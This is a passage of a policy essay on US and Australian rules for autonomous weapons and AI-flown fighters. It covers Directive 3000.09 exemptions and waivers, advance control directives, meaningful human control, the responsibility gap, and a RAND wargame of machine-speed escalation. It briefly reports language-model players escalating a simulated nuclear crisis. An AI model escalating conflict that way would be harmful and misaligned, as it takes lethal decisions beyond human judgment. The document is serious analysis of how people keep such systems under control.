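Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior reviews, although they still need testing, a legal review and approval through the ordinary process:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which their designers intend them to act autonomously.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks.
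- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed vehicles or vessels with nobody aboard.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, which might include jamming.

The exemptions from senior review for autonomous weapons cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. A Patriot battery in automatic mode appears to qualify as a base defence, so a system like those that shot down two allied jets could enter service without that review.

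The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles could matter more for AI-flown fighters. Weapons defending bases and crewed vehicles are exempt only if they are for local defence against sudden or massed attacks, but this exemption has no such condition. The Air Force could therefore argue that a supervised fighter escorting uncrewed bombers is exempt, even if it attacks approaching fighters from a long way off. The exemption covers materiel targets, and whether a fighter with a pilot inside counts as one is debatable because the Directive relies on a separate Pentagon dictionary to define "materiel". Exempting the escort would probably strain the exemption's purpose, and a future version of the Directive could rule it out with one sentence.

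The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on their intended use. An aircraft with all the sensors and software needed to choose its own targets could still avoid senior review if the Air Force intended it to attack only what an operator selected. The service applies the exemption itself and must record why, and a working group of officials from across the Pentagon advises it on request. Afterwards, the senior commanders responsible for operations need approval to use or modify the aircraft to act autonomously. This requirement would presumably also apply to the head of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the command operating by October 2027.

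In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior reviews at the request of one of the officials who conduct them. The Directive sets no expiry date for a waiver and does not define urgency. The weapon must still undergo testing and a separate legal review, but the three officials would no longer have to confirm that either had happened. The need for a waiver is likely to arise in a war against a capable enemy, when tests are most likely to be incomplete and mistakes could spread the conflict.

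### A platform-integrated fighter under the Directive

Suppose the Air Force wants one platform-integrated fighter to patrol an area 100 kilometres across for two hours and shoot down any enemy fighter it finds. The aircraft is an autonomous weapon because its software would choose which fighters to attack, and it would still be one if a supervisor were added on the ground. Ordering it on a particular day to attack only one formation that an operator had selected would not change this either, because a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes still needs review as an autonomous one. An offensive patrol fits none of the exemptions, so the fighter would need both senior reviews or a waiver.

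An AI-flown fighter might pass the first review, which requires a suitable design and a plan for testing. The second would be much harder to pass on present evidence. Reviewers would need to see how the fighter identified aircraft while an enemy was jamming and deceiving it, but in public tests everyone has known the opponents' identity in advance.

The 2023 Directive has no separate rule for what the fighter must do if its link fails 70 minutes into a patrol. Designers must allow for failures caused by degraded communications and jamming, and the general duty to stop or seek input still applies. If officials approved the fighter to work without supervision, it may keep selecting and attacking enemy fighters for the remaining 50 minutes. If an enemy fighter flees the patrol area, the AI fighter must break off because it cannot ask an operator for permission to follow. After two hours, it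 must stop attacking. The Directive does not specify where it should fly next.

The position is less clear if the approval assumed that someone would supervise the weapon. The Directive requires a supervised weapon to be designed so that operators can stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage, which they cannot do without a communications link. Continuing to attack after losing the link would arguably go beyond what the officials had approved, but the Directive does not expressly require the weapon to hold its fire. The officials would be wise to state in the approval what the weapon should do if it loses the link.

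An aircraft that the Air Force had classified as semi-autonomous could finish attacking a formation that an operator selected before the link failed, but it could not select another. Instructing a CCA to "keep attacking under your last orders" would therefore be acceptable only if those orders identified particular targets.

### Disputes over the standard and the reviewers

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised Directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. One reason for such criticism is that officials can approve almost anything as "appropriate" human judgment. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 revision, acknowledged at the time that it bans no particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). He later told NOTUS that the text was meant to be adaptable to new technologies.

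Flexibility is useful because a rule requiring human approval of every shot might suit an aircraft attacking a parked truck but would be useless for a gun that has to stop an incoming missile within seconds. That advantage does not explain why the Directive lacks narrower standards for different kinds of weapon. The Pentagon could, for example, limit how long an offensive fighter may keep selecting targets after a commander last reviewed the situation, without applying that limit to defensive guns.

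Just Security argues that people use "autonomous weapons" and related terms to mean different things, and recommends tightening the Directive's definitions without rewriting the whole policy. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American research institute CSIS, goes further, proposing to treat a software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. The proposal addresses a gap, because the Directive excludes systems that are not weapons. If a separate program finds a target and recommends it to an operator, who sends a CCA to attack, the CCA is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. The program may have done most of the selecting, yet the senior reviewers might never examine that program.

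Opinions also differ on whether the review restrains autonomous weapons or helps the armed forces acquire them. According to Lawfare, its scope was so unclear before 2023 that some Pentagon leaders treated it as a bureaucratic barrier to developing these weapons. The 2023 revision added a flow chart and the working group. Breaking Defense reported that advocates and experts found the new version more helpful to developers, with no major new limits. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, wrote that it seemed designed to speed weapons into service. A Pentagon official quoted by the U.S. Department of War called it "a clarification, not a major change". These accounts are compatible, because a clearer procedure tells developers what they have to prove and so can get a weapon into service sooner even if the standards stay the same.

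The Directive does not require reviewers to publish which weapons they approve, refuse or exempt by waiver, so it is hard to judge how strict the reviews are. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth in 2026 to ask what the Pentagon was considering for the update, but he had received no reply when NOTUS interviewed him. The Pentagon has good reason to keep some details secret, since an enemy who knew how a fighter identified targets could build better decoys. A yearly count of approvals, refusals and waivers would reveal far less, and Congress could examine the sensitive details in private.

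The officials who conduct the reviews work for the department that wants the weapons. They have different responsibilities, and the Pentagon's director of operational testing is represented on the working group, but the group has no members from outside the government. Commanders have a strong reason to avoid weapons that might hit their own side, and Horowitz told NOTUS that he is less concerned about possible changes to the Directive because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability. But the Army had the same reason before 2003 and still left known problems with Patriot uncorrected.

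An October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, gives more recent grounds for doubt. Before an autonomous weapon that uses AI is fielded, reviewers must confirm that its use will be consistent with the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April. The division responsible for the plan had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

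The GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including tools for identifying targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the responsible-AI guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. The survey did not audit the Directive's senior reviews, but those reviews depend on monitoring and testing by people elsewhere in the Pentagon, which the three reviewing officials cannot do themselves.

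### Anthropic's contract and Congress's bill

In early 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, tried to impose a stricter limit through its contract with the Pentagon. According to the Associated Press's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), it wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Hegseth wanted the military to be free to put it to any lawful use, with the Pentagon judging what was lawful. Trump then moved to bar Claude from the whole federal government, and Hegseth tried to have Anthropic classed as a "supply chain risk", a label intended to keep foreign enemies from sabotaging national security systems. Anthropic responded with a lawsuit.

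The Associated Press paraphrases both sides without quoting the contract, so its account does not show exactly what each demanded. It does not report an outcome for the lawsuit or mention any plan to put Claude in an aircraft. According to NOTUS, Claude was reportedly involved in organising strikes during the war with Iran, which would make it an attack-planning tool rather than an AI pilot.

The two sides disagreed on a point the Directive leaves open. "Any lawful use" would include a fully autonomous weapon that had passed its legal and senior reviews, while Anthropic wanted to exclude such weapons whatever the reviewers decided. There is a good argument that elected leaders, who answer for how a country fights, should not need a supplier's permission to use a weapon. But a developer may know its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does, and refusing to supply the model for a particular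 use is one of the few checks that the Pentagon does not control.

Trump's June memorandum sided with Hegseth. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), it orders the government to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. If agencies apply the order consistently, suppliers will be able to refuse the work but not set conditions on it.

Congress could set limits that would be harder to remove, because a defense secretary can revise a directive but not a law. The Senate's version of the annual defense bill would write some of the Directive's testing requirements into law and require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons. It would also forbid the military from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not specify those levels. The bill had not reached the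 Senate floor when NOTUS described it in the months before the September deadline. Horowitz supports legislation that would make humans central to decisions about using force.

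## Advance control directives: setting the limits before the flight

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 lets commanders exercise their judgment while planning a weapon's use, but it does not specify what they must decide in advance or how to record it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that, before an autonomous system goes out of contact, a commander sign an "advance control directive" that sets out what the system may do until someone can reach it again. If the idea works, people could control an AI-flown aircraft without approving each shot.

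Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, took the model from medicine. Since the 1970s, patients have signed advance care directives to refuse treatments, such as tube feeding, that doctors might otherwise give them once they can no longer decide for themselves. She thinks commanders need something similar for machines that act too fast for a person to follow, do so little for so long that people stop paying attention, or are too numerous for one person to watch. An AI-flown fighter might circle over empty sea for an hour and then fight for 30 seconds, so its commander could face the first two problems on one flight.

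### What a directive contains and who signs it

Devitt suggests nine kinds of content and leaves the details to each country. A directive would describe the system, including its weaknesses, and the terrain, weather and other conditions it needs. It would list the missions the commander authorises and their limits, the legal rules that apply, and the commander's own goals, values and attitude to risk. It would divide responsibility between the manufacturer, the commander and any subordinates. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged equipment, and the records the system must keep for later review.

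Most of the work on an advance control directive comes before it is signed. A team of lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and others would run the mission many times in a simulator with the commander. They could slow down a fast fight so that the commander could examine each decision, or speed up a dull patrol. They would then load the resulting orders and check that the system had received and correctly interpreted them. Without that check, a crew may not know which orders the aircraft is following. In 2017, a Reaper flew off with an old list of waypoints that its crew believed they had replaced.

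The officer who prepares the directive would sign it, and Devitt expects them to know the system intimately. She suggests that "perhaps as a general rule" the higher commander should also have to understand the directive and accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment. But she expects senior leaders to work from a summary, so the commander who is ultimately responsible would know less than the officer who prepared the directive.

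She says a directive applies for "a specified temporal period" but gives no rule for choosing the period, renewing the directive or ending it early. Patients can normally withdraw an advance directive while they can still make decisions, but a commander could withdraw his only while the link to the aircraft worked. The aircraft would therefore need its own clock and would have to stop attacking when the period ended, whether or not anyone could reach it.

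Devitt holds a person morally responsible for a decision only if he made it freely, knew enough about the circumstances and could act on his intentions. Legal responsibility also requires an adequate connection between the system and an identifiable person who directs it and answers for what it does. The directive is meant to provide that connection and to leave evidence of what the commander knew, whose advice he took and which risks he accepted. If his superiors pressured him or gave him only the facts that suited them, he would not be fully responsible, even if he had signed the directive.

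Devitt argues only that a weapon ought to have a directive if it is justified, not that any particular weapon is justified. Australia, her case study, has not adopted the idea.

### Australia's system of control

Australia has, however, published a broader framework that a directive could fit into. In a 2019 paper to the United Nations' talks on autonomous weapons, it described its "system of control", in which people control a weapon through many decisions over its whole life. Sanders (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, illustrates the idea with a soldier's rifle. A government decides to buy it, testers establish how it performs, lawyers check that it is legal, instructors train the soldier, commanders set rules on when he may fire, and, last, the soldier decides whether to pull the trigger.

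Sanders, a legal researcher and former army officer, counts nine stages in the Australian system, beginning with the government's strategic priorities. Devitt condenses them into five. For an AI-flown fighter, they would work roughly as follows:

1. The government decides what kind of aircraft it wants, and engineers design it within the limits of law and policy.
2. Testers measure its performance, lawyers review its legality, and the people who will use it train and qualify.
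3. Before a deployment, political and military leaders issue strategic guidance, choose the weapons and decide the limits on their operation.
4. The government approves the deployment, and the force completes its final training.
5. Commanders set the rules of engagement, the permitted targets and the operating procedures for each mission.

Investigators can evaluate any of these stages after the event, and the armed forces must keep a record of decisions for them to check. A directive would belong mainly to the fifth stage. It would gather the limits set by earlier decisions into one document, and investigators could use the aircraft's recordings to compare what the commander authorised with what the aircraft did.

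The system does not require a person to take part in every attack. As Sanders interprets it, a fully autonomous weapon could lawfully carry out lethal strikes with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it, if the earlier controls were good enough. Transcend Media Service's *Australia Ignoring Moral Red Lines with Unregulated AI Warfare* reports that Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, told the UN Security Council that "decisions of life and death must never be delegated to machines", which appears to be a stricter view. The two positions are compatible only if deploying the weapon counts as the decision of life and death.

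Australia's armed forces still use this layered approach. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) includes testing, training and reviews after an incident among the layers. It also requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" at each point in a system's life. An officer who hands over the role must document the transfer and explain the system's risks and limitations to the successor. Sanders warned in 2024 that with so many stages, everyone may assume that legal compliance is someone else's responsibility, and these requirements are a sensible response to that danger.

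The policy is less clear about who is accountable for a particular mission. Its examples of Accountable Officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who buy and manage equipment. They can delegate authority down the chain of command but remain accountable. If an aircraft attacked the wrong target, investigators might have to decide whether the official who managed the fleet or the commander who sent the aircraft was accountable. An advance control directive would at least identify the commander.

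Australian officers also lack an agreed standard for these decisions. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, welcomes the new policy but notes that no published doctrine tells a commander what standard he must meet when AI recommends a target. In the article's hypothetical example, an officer has 90 seconds to approve a strike, including 30 for his legal adviser, and must invent a procedure on the spot. Although he is in the loop, he has less time to think than someone who prepares a directive over several weeks.

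As Sanders acknowledges, the system of control is largely the existing way of buying and using weapons under a new name. It is therefore easy to adopt, but adopting it may change nothing. According to Strategic Study India's *The Canberra Working Group* (2020), an international group of experts meeting in Canberra in 2019 expected the essential checks on an autonomous aircraft to be much the same as those on a crewed one. They may well be right about the checks, but a crewed aircraft also has a pilot who can notice problems the checks missed.

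### The "wider loop"

The Netherlands' advisory councils on international affairs and international law took a similar position in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015). They argued that a person could be in a "wider loop" even when nobody approved the individual attack, but that this required people to play a prominent part in choosing the characteristics of permitted targets and in deciding to deploy the weapon. An advance control directive is a practical way to meet both conditions.

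Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal scholar, makes a related argument from how armed forces already choose targets. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she describes control as distributed among the many people who select a target, check it, choose a weapon and estimate the harm. A pilot who drops a guided bomb on planned coordinates depends on their work and may be unable to see what is there. Looking only at what the pilot controls therefore gives a misleading picture of how much human control there is.

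Her description fits the Reaper strikes well, since they involve analysts, commanders and crews. But removing the last person may still matter. In Iraq in 2003, one F/A-18 survived because a Patriot battery's officers checked the data instead of launching as ordered. A distributed system has this protection only if someone near the end of the chain can still refuse an order.

Much of the dispute concerns "meaningful human control", a phrase with no agreed definition. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini take it to mean that people must be able to prevent a malfunction from causing disaster, be accountable for what happens, and make the moral decisions themselves. The kind of control may vary by weapon, but people must keep all three roles. In an earlier paper, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue that the most important question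 is who controls the last interaction between a person and the weapon before it uses force.

With an advance control directive, the commander's last interaction may be signing the directive or sending a message just before the link fails. He can still perform the second and third roles at that point, but he can no longer intervene if something goes wrong. Losing that ability is a real drawback. Automatic limits aboard the aircraft would have to replace his intervention, and the case for a directive depends on how good those limits are.

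But control at the moment of firing also has weaknesses. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) quote the American delegation to the UN talks, which pointed out that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve strikes exercises little or no judgment. Powell reports in *Australia invests billions in AI ‘killer drones’ while resisting global ban* that Deane-Peter Baker, an Australian professor of military ethics, does not regard a human in the loop as the final answer for autonomous weapons, because it requires a reliable link.

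### A defensive patrol

Suppose enemy cruise missiles and drones have been attacking a port, and a commander wants one platform-integrated jet, armed with six missiles, to guard the approach from the sea. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Term | What the commander authorises |
|---|---|
| Area | A box of airspace over the sea, 80 by 50 kilometres |
| Duration | 90 minutes, from 10:00 to 11:30 |
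| Target class | Cruise missiles and uncrewed attack aircraft flying towards the port |
| Shots | Two, then none until a named officer renews permission |
| Recall | The commander or either of two deputies can order the jet home at any time |
| Link loss | Start no new attacks, wait ten minutes for the link to return, then fly home along a set corridor |

Say the jet fires at 10:20 and again at 10:25. It must then hold fire while an officer examines its recordings, and at 10:35 she allows two more shots. The link fails at 10:50 with another missile already in the air. That missile has its own seeker, so it continues, but the jet may not start another attack. At 11:00 the jet heads home by a route already given to friendly air defence crews, a precaution that might have helped the British Tornado in 2003.

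Under the rule for link loss, an enemy with a good jammer can remove the port's defender. The commander could instead let the jet use its remaining shot until 11:30. For up to 40 minutes, it could then attack with no possibility of human intervention. The better rule depends on how much damage the port would suffer without the jet and how likely the jet is to shoot down the wrong target. Under a directive, someone has to make these strategic judgments before take-off.

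The chance of a mistake depends partly on how many harmless aircraft the jet encounters. Suppose that 200 non-hostile tracks appear in the area during a patrol, and the software wrongly identifies one in 10,000 as an enemy missile or drone. The expected number of wrong identifications per patrol is

200 × 1/10,000 = 0.02

or one in every 50 patrols. An air force flying ten such patrols a day would make a mistake about every five days. If it closed the airspace to other traffic and only ten non-hostile tracks remained, the expected number would be

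10 × 1/10,000 = 0.001

or one in every 1,000 patrols, which is about one every 100 days. The commander would have made the aircraft 20 times safer in this respect without changing its software. (The proportion of its shots that were wrong would also depend on how many real attackers came, as with Patriot in Iraq.)

This calculation assumes that the software's error rate stays the same, which may be too optimistic. Airliners that broadcast their identity and follow a published route are easy to recognise, and they are the aircraft that will obey the closure. The aircraft that remain in the area may be lost, damaged or unable to transmit. If the software misidentified one in 500 of them, the expected number of misidentifications would be 10 × 1/500, or 0.02 again, so the closure would not have reduced it. Testers therefore need to measure the error rate on the kinds of aircraft that are likely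 to stray into a closed area.

The two-shot limit caps the number of wrong shots a jet can take before a person has to review them, though it does not make identification more accurate. It is mainly a safeguard against errors with a common cause, because if errors were independent, the chance of three or more in one patrol would be only about one in a million, even with 200 tracks. If a faulty update made every aircraft look like a cruise missile, a jet without the limit could fire all six of its missiles at innocent aircraft. The limit would stop it after two, as long as the officer checked the recordings before renewing permission. Twenty jets with the same faulty software could still fire 40 missiles, so the directive would also need a limit for the whole fleet.

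Limits like these have some official support. Australia co-sponsored draft articles, circulated by the United Nations (2023), that list measures to restrict a weapon's types of target and the duration, area and scale of its operation. But the articles leave the specific limits to whoever uses the weapon, so a directive with the same headings as this one could allow 60 hours, any aircraft and unlimited shots.

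### Situations nobody foresaw

Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that advance directives in medicine often fail to produce the outcomes that matter. Illnesses change quickly, and patients cannot discuss every combination of disease and treatment beforehand. War is even harder to plan for, because the enemy deliberately creates situations that the plan does not cover. Devitt also mentions the 1982 battle of Goose Green in the Falklands, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster.

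She replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions whose consequences they accept. The commander can forbid any attack that he has not expressly permitted. He then has to foresee only the situations in which the jet should shoot, and needs no special rule for a hijacked airliner, a defecting pilot or a weather balloon. The jet will sometimes fail to stop a real attack that looks unfamiliar, but that is often acceptable on a defensive patrol, especially if guns and missiles near the port provide a second line of defence.

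This works only if the jet can detect that a situation is outside its permission. It can easily check time, place and the number of shots, but it may be unable to check identity, since a new kind of decoy, or an airliner with unusual damage, might look exactly like something on the list. Devitt gives the example of a ground robot that classifies cardboard cut-outs of wheels as an enemy truck with 95 percent confidence. A working paper submitted to the United Nations (2019) accepts that limits on task, time and area may reduce a weapon's unpredictability to some extent, but warns that machine learning adds unpredictability of its own. The commander should therefore rely most on limits that don't require the software to identify objects.

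### Judgments that go stale

The commander also has to judge proportionality before the patrol begins. At eight in the morning, he might reasonably expect any wreckage to fall into empty sea. By eleven, a ferry full of refugees could be crossing the area. The expected advantage could also change, because stopping a drone on its way to the port is worth less if the last ships have left. The jet's sensors might detect the ferry, but they would not reveal that the port was empty.

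The Australian Human Rights Commission doubts that software could make up for this. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*, the Commission told a parliamentary subcommittee that AI arguably cannot comply with the proportionality rule because it cannot understand the value of human life. If the Commission is right, the jet must depend on the judgment its commander made before the flight, however long ago that was.

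Commanders already rely on earlier judgments when they fire a cruise missile, which may take an hour or more to arrive. But the missile flies to a place that somebody has examined, while the jet could attack anywhere in its box. The commander can, however, choose a mission for which his judgment will stay valid. Sanders explains that under Australia's system, a control can prevent a weapon from carrying out strikes when it cannot adequately assess the relevant factors. In this example, the navy could close the sea beneath the patrol, and the jet could hold fire whenever it detected a ship below. Over a city, no such precaution would be good enough, and the commander should refuse to sign.

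Keeping the permission period short also reduces the chance of a change that would alter the commander's judgment. If that chance were 2 percent in any hour, it would be about 3 percent over a 90-minute patrol and about 18 percent over ten hours. Officers could also renew permission during the flight after checking that nothing important had changed.

A working paper circulated by the United Nations (2023) sets a stricter standard. The people who authorise a weapon must be able to adjust, interrupt or deactivate it if it would otherwise continue outside the situation they had judged. The patrol nearly meets this standard because losing the link ends its permission to start an attack. A jet that could keep attacking for another 40 minutes would not meet it.

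### Commanders who cannot understand the aircraft

A directive is of little use if the person signing it cannot predict what the aircraft will do. The article on The Cove describes commanders who must answer for recommendations from AI they did not build or review and cannot fully audit. An officer would be in the same position with an aircraft that had a learned air-combat policy from one company, an airframe from another and an update made the night before.

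Devitt wants commanders to know from tests and training when an autonomous system works and when it fails, as pilots do with missiles whose seeker code they have never read. Commanders do not need to understand the neural network as an engineer would. Devitt also wants them to have enough skill in probability to interpret a claim such as "95 percent confident". She describes an existing wargame tool that introduces sensor errors, delays and corrupted messages, so that people can see how decisions change as information gets worse.

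The reply is convincing only if somebody tests the commander as well as the aircraft. Instructors could give him 50 unfamiliar situations, ask in which ones the jet would shoot, and compare his answers with what it does in the simulator. If he often predicts that the jet will hold fire when it shoots, he isn't ready to sign. He would have to repeat at least part of the test after any important update, which would conflict with the U.S. Air Force's hope of correcting its aircraft's software overnight.

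Such tests take time and money, and an armed force under pressure may come to treat the directive as paperwork. Devitt worries that serious decisions could become a "box ticking ritual". The danger would grow as armed forces build up the library of old directives she expects, since copying last month's limits is much quicker than checking whether they still make sense.

### The responsibility gap

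The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime committed by a truly autonomous weapon. Its programmers may have warned the buyer of its limitations, and they cannot predict everything that a learning system will do. The commander deployed the weapon but did not control which target it chose. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow believes that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths it causes, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. This lack of a responsible person is called the responsibility gap.

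Even if a commander accepts responsibility by signing a directive, it may be unfair to blame him for what the aircraft does. Sparrow noted that armies already hold officers responsible for artillery shells that go astray, but argued that holding them responsible becomes less fair as more depends on choices the weapon makes itself. Devitt recognizes this problem and describes a "cooked" soldier, who takes the blame for a decision although the surrounding technology has left him unaware of the facts and unable to act on them. A commander who signed a directive in ignorance would be the same kind of scapegoat.

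Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a more promising reply in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions, neither of which requires a person to approve each action. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation. An airliner's presence, for example, is a reason not to shoot, and the jet must reliably hold fire because of it. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise that others may rightly hold him responsible for its effects.

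Suppose the patrol shoots down an airliner with a broken transponder. If the commander had ignored advice to close the airspace, investigators could trace the passengers' deaths to him. If a tester had hidden the software's poor results on damaged aircraft, the tester would be mainly responsible. But if nobody had ever examined how the jet identified such aircraft, the tracing condition would have failed before take-off, and nobody should have let the jet fly. The two conditions are therefore more useful for deciding whether to use the weapon at all than for finding someone to blame afterwards.

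A carefully tested aircraft operating within sensible limits could still kill people because of a fault that nobody could have found. Ordinary weapons have such faults too, and they can cause tragic deaths without anyone having committed a crime. Sparrow could fairly reply that learned software will make such deaths much more common. Whether it does depends on how well tests predict the software's behaviour in air combat, and there is not yet enough public evidence to tell.

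International law offers another remedy when no individual is guilty. Rain Liivoja, a law professor, told the Australian subcommittee that an autonomous weapon might break the law without any person having the intent needed for a crime, but that the state that chose to use it would still be responsible. The Human Rights Commission had warned of a "responsibility vacuum", but Liivoja's view persuaded the subcommittee, the Parliament of Australia reports. State responsibility can lead to an apology and compensation for the families, but it does not punish anyone or give an officer a personal reason to be careful. Devitt has a different reason for wanting to tie each use of force to specific people. She considers this critical to the legitimacy of a country's actions in war, and to other countries' understanding of whether those actions were appropriate and proportionate.

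### Dignity

Some people would object even to a perfectly accurate machine with a fully responsible commander. They hold that a person has a right not to die because a machine sorted him into a category, and that killing can be justified only if another human being has considered it. Amoroso and Tamburrini require a moral agent, and not an artificial one, to make decisions that affect a person's life.

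Defenders of the directive can reply that a human did decide, because the commander considered whether to kill and the machine only carried out his instructions. Soldiers have long killed people they could not see with shells and bombs, which cannot consider a victim's dignity and kill whoever is where they land. It is hard to see why killing people with a jet that can call off an attack would show them less respect than killing them with a shell.

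The comparison with artillery is strong, but a gunner usually has a particular place in mind, and often particular people, while the commander who signs a directive approves a description and the machine later decides who matches it. He may not know that a certain person was there until that person is dead. Better-written limits are unlikely to satisfy those who think that respect requires someone to consider the individual case.

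A commander can avoid most of the conflict by limiting which types of target the jet may attack. The example patrol may attack only missiles and uncrewed aircraft, so it would kill people only by mistake or with falling wreckage. If the directive also covered crewed bombers, the jet would, by design, kill people whom no human had individually chosen. The directive could require an operator's consent for those attacks, as Byrnes suggested for the FQ-X. But consent would need a working link, so the jet would have to let through any bomber that arrived after the link failed.

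## RAND's wargame of machines in a crisis

An advance control directive covers only the aircraft of the commander who signs it. Even if both sides set sensible limits, their aircraft may start a battle that neither commander wanted. RAND, an American research institute, explored this danger in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), which describes a wargame about a crisis in East Asia. In a wargame, people play the governments or armed forces in an imagined conflict and decide what to do at each step.

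The game was set in a future in which China dominated East Asia. The United States, Japan and South Korea were working to limit its power, and both sides had AI and autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, who led the study, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether a conflict could escalate at machine speed if machines made the decisions.

### From a blockade to a missile attack

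The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, published a move-by-move account of the game. Japan and the United States mostly kept people in charge of decisions and sent machines to the scene. China left many decisions to AI, but more of its ships and submarines had people aboard because it had been slow to modernise its forces.

China first declared that it would impose its will on the region. The Americans used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the central AI that advised Chinese commanders, but this had little effect because the carrier was so old-fashioned. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous for the exercise, which China watched without intervening.

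Next, China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The two allies judged this unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties. China declared victory, and the American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers if play had continued.

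According to Sasakawa, RAND concluded that escalation is less likely, and a miscalculation less harmful, when people make the decisions and machines are at risk. The reverse, with machines deciding and people at risk, is the most dangerous arrangement, and was China's in the wargame. But the safer arrangement left Japan and the United States reacting to China, which decided when to escalate.

RAND also concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Sasakawa's account more clearly supports two other explanations, that the Americans did not understand what the AI was trying to do with its destroyer and that China found it easy to attack uncrewed ships and aircraft. The allies chose to sink the submarine after deciding that China had gone too far, so the sinking does not look like an accident caused by speed. Wong says the first deaths "really raised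 the temperature".

The players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to show resolve, much as a government might put its forces on alert. The other side can't see a software setting, so it has to be told about the change and believe it. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that someone wants to calm a crisis. A jet that turns away may be backing down or getting into a better firing position, and its opponent's software would have to tell which.

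RAND found that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, but that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker commitment to an ally. This is more encouraging than Kreuzer's warning that allies could see uncrewed aircraft as a sign of half-hearted commitment.

### What one game can show

RAND called its study exploratory, and it was one game with few players. The game shows that a crisis could plausibly develop this way, but not how likely that is. A different group playing China might have kept the destroyer at home. The AI systems in the game also did not exist, so their behaviour presumably came from what people imagined such machines would do.

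An article in War on the Rocks, an American site on defence policy, argues that a game played once or twice is most useful for learning how and why the players made their decisions. On that basis, the Americans' bewilderment at the destroyer is better evidence than the final missile attack. Heath (2023), also of RAND, is more sceptical. In *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, he warns analysts against studying escalation or deterrence with games built to simulate combat, because political questions need different information. RAND designed this game to study deterrence, so his objection applies less directly to it.

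CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes larger crisis games, held in early 2023, in which experienced national security professionals were randomly given different information about how far a rival had adopted AI. The information made little difference to how they judged the risk of escalation. However, the games tested what people thought about a rival's AI and did not let two sides' machines react to each other.

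No published wargame from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested autonomous combat aircraft. The Atlantic Council's March 2026 wargame featured autonomous undersea vehicles. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI systems play two nuclear-armed countries in a border crisis. They ran the game too few times, with too many factors changing at once, to establish why the AI players escalated, which may simply reflect a tendency to act. How a language model behaves as a head of government is also a poor guide to how software would fly a combat aircraft.

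### Two patrols over disputed islands

A shorter example shows more clearly how speed could matter. Suppose countries A and B each keep two platform-integrated jets on patrol near islands that both claim. A's commander lets each jet fire on a military aircraft that comes within 50 kilometres and locks a fire-control radar on to it, because a lock is often the last step before a shot. B's commander is stricter about shooting first. His jets may fire only if someone launches a missile at their patrol, but they may then attack every aircraft in the group responsible. (The rules and times are invented.)

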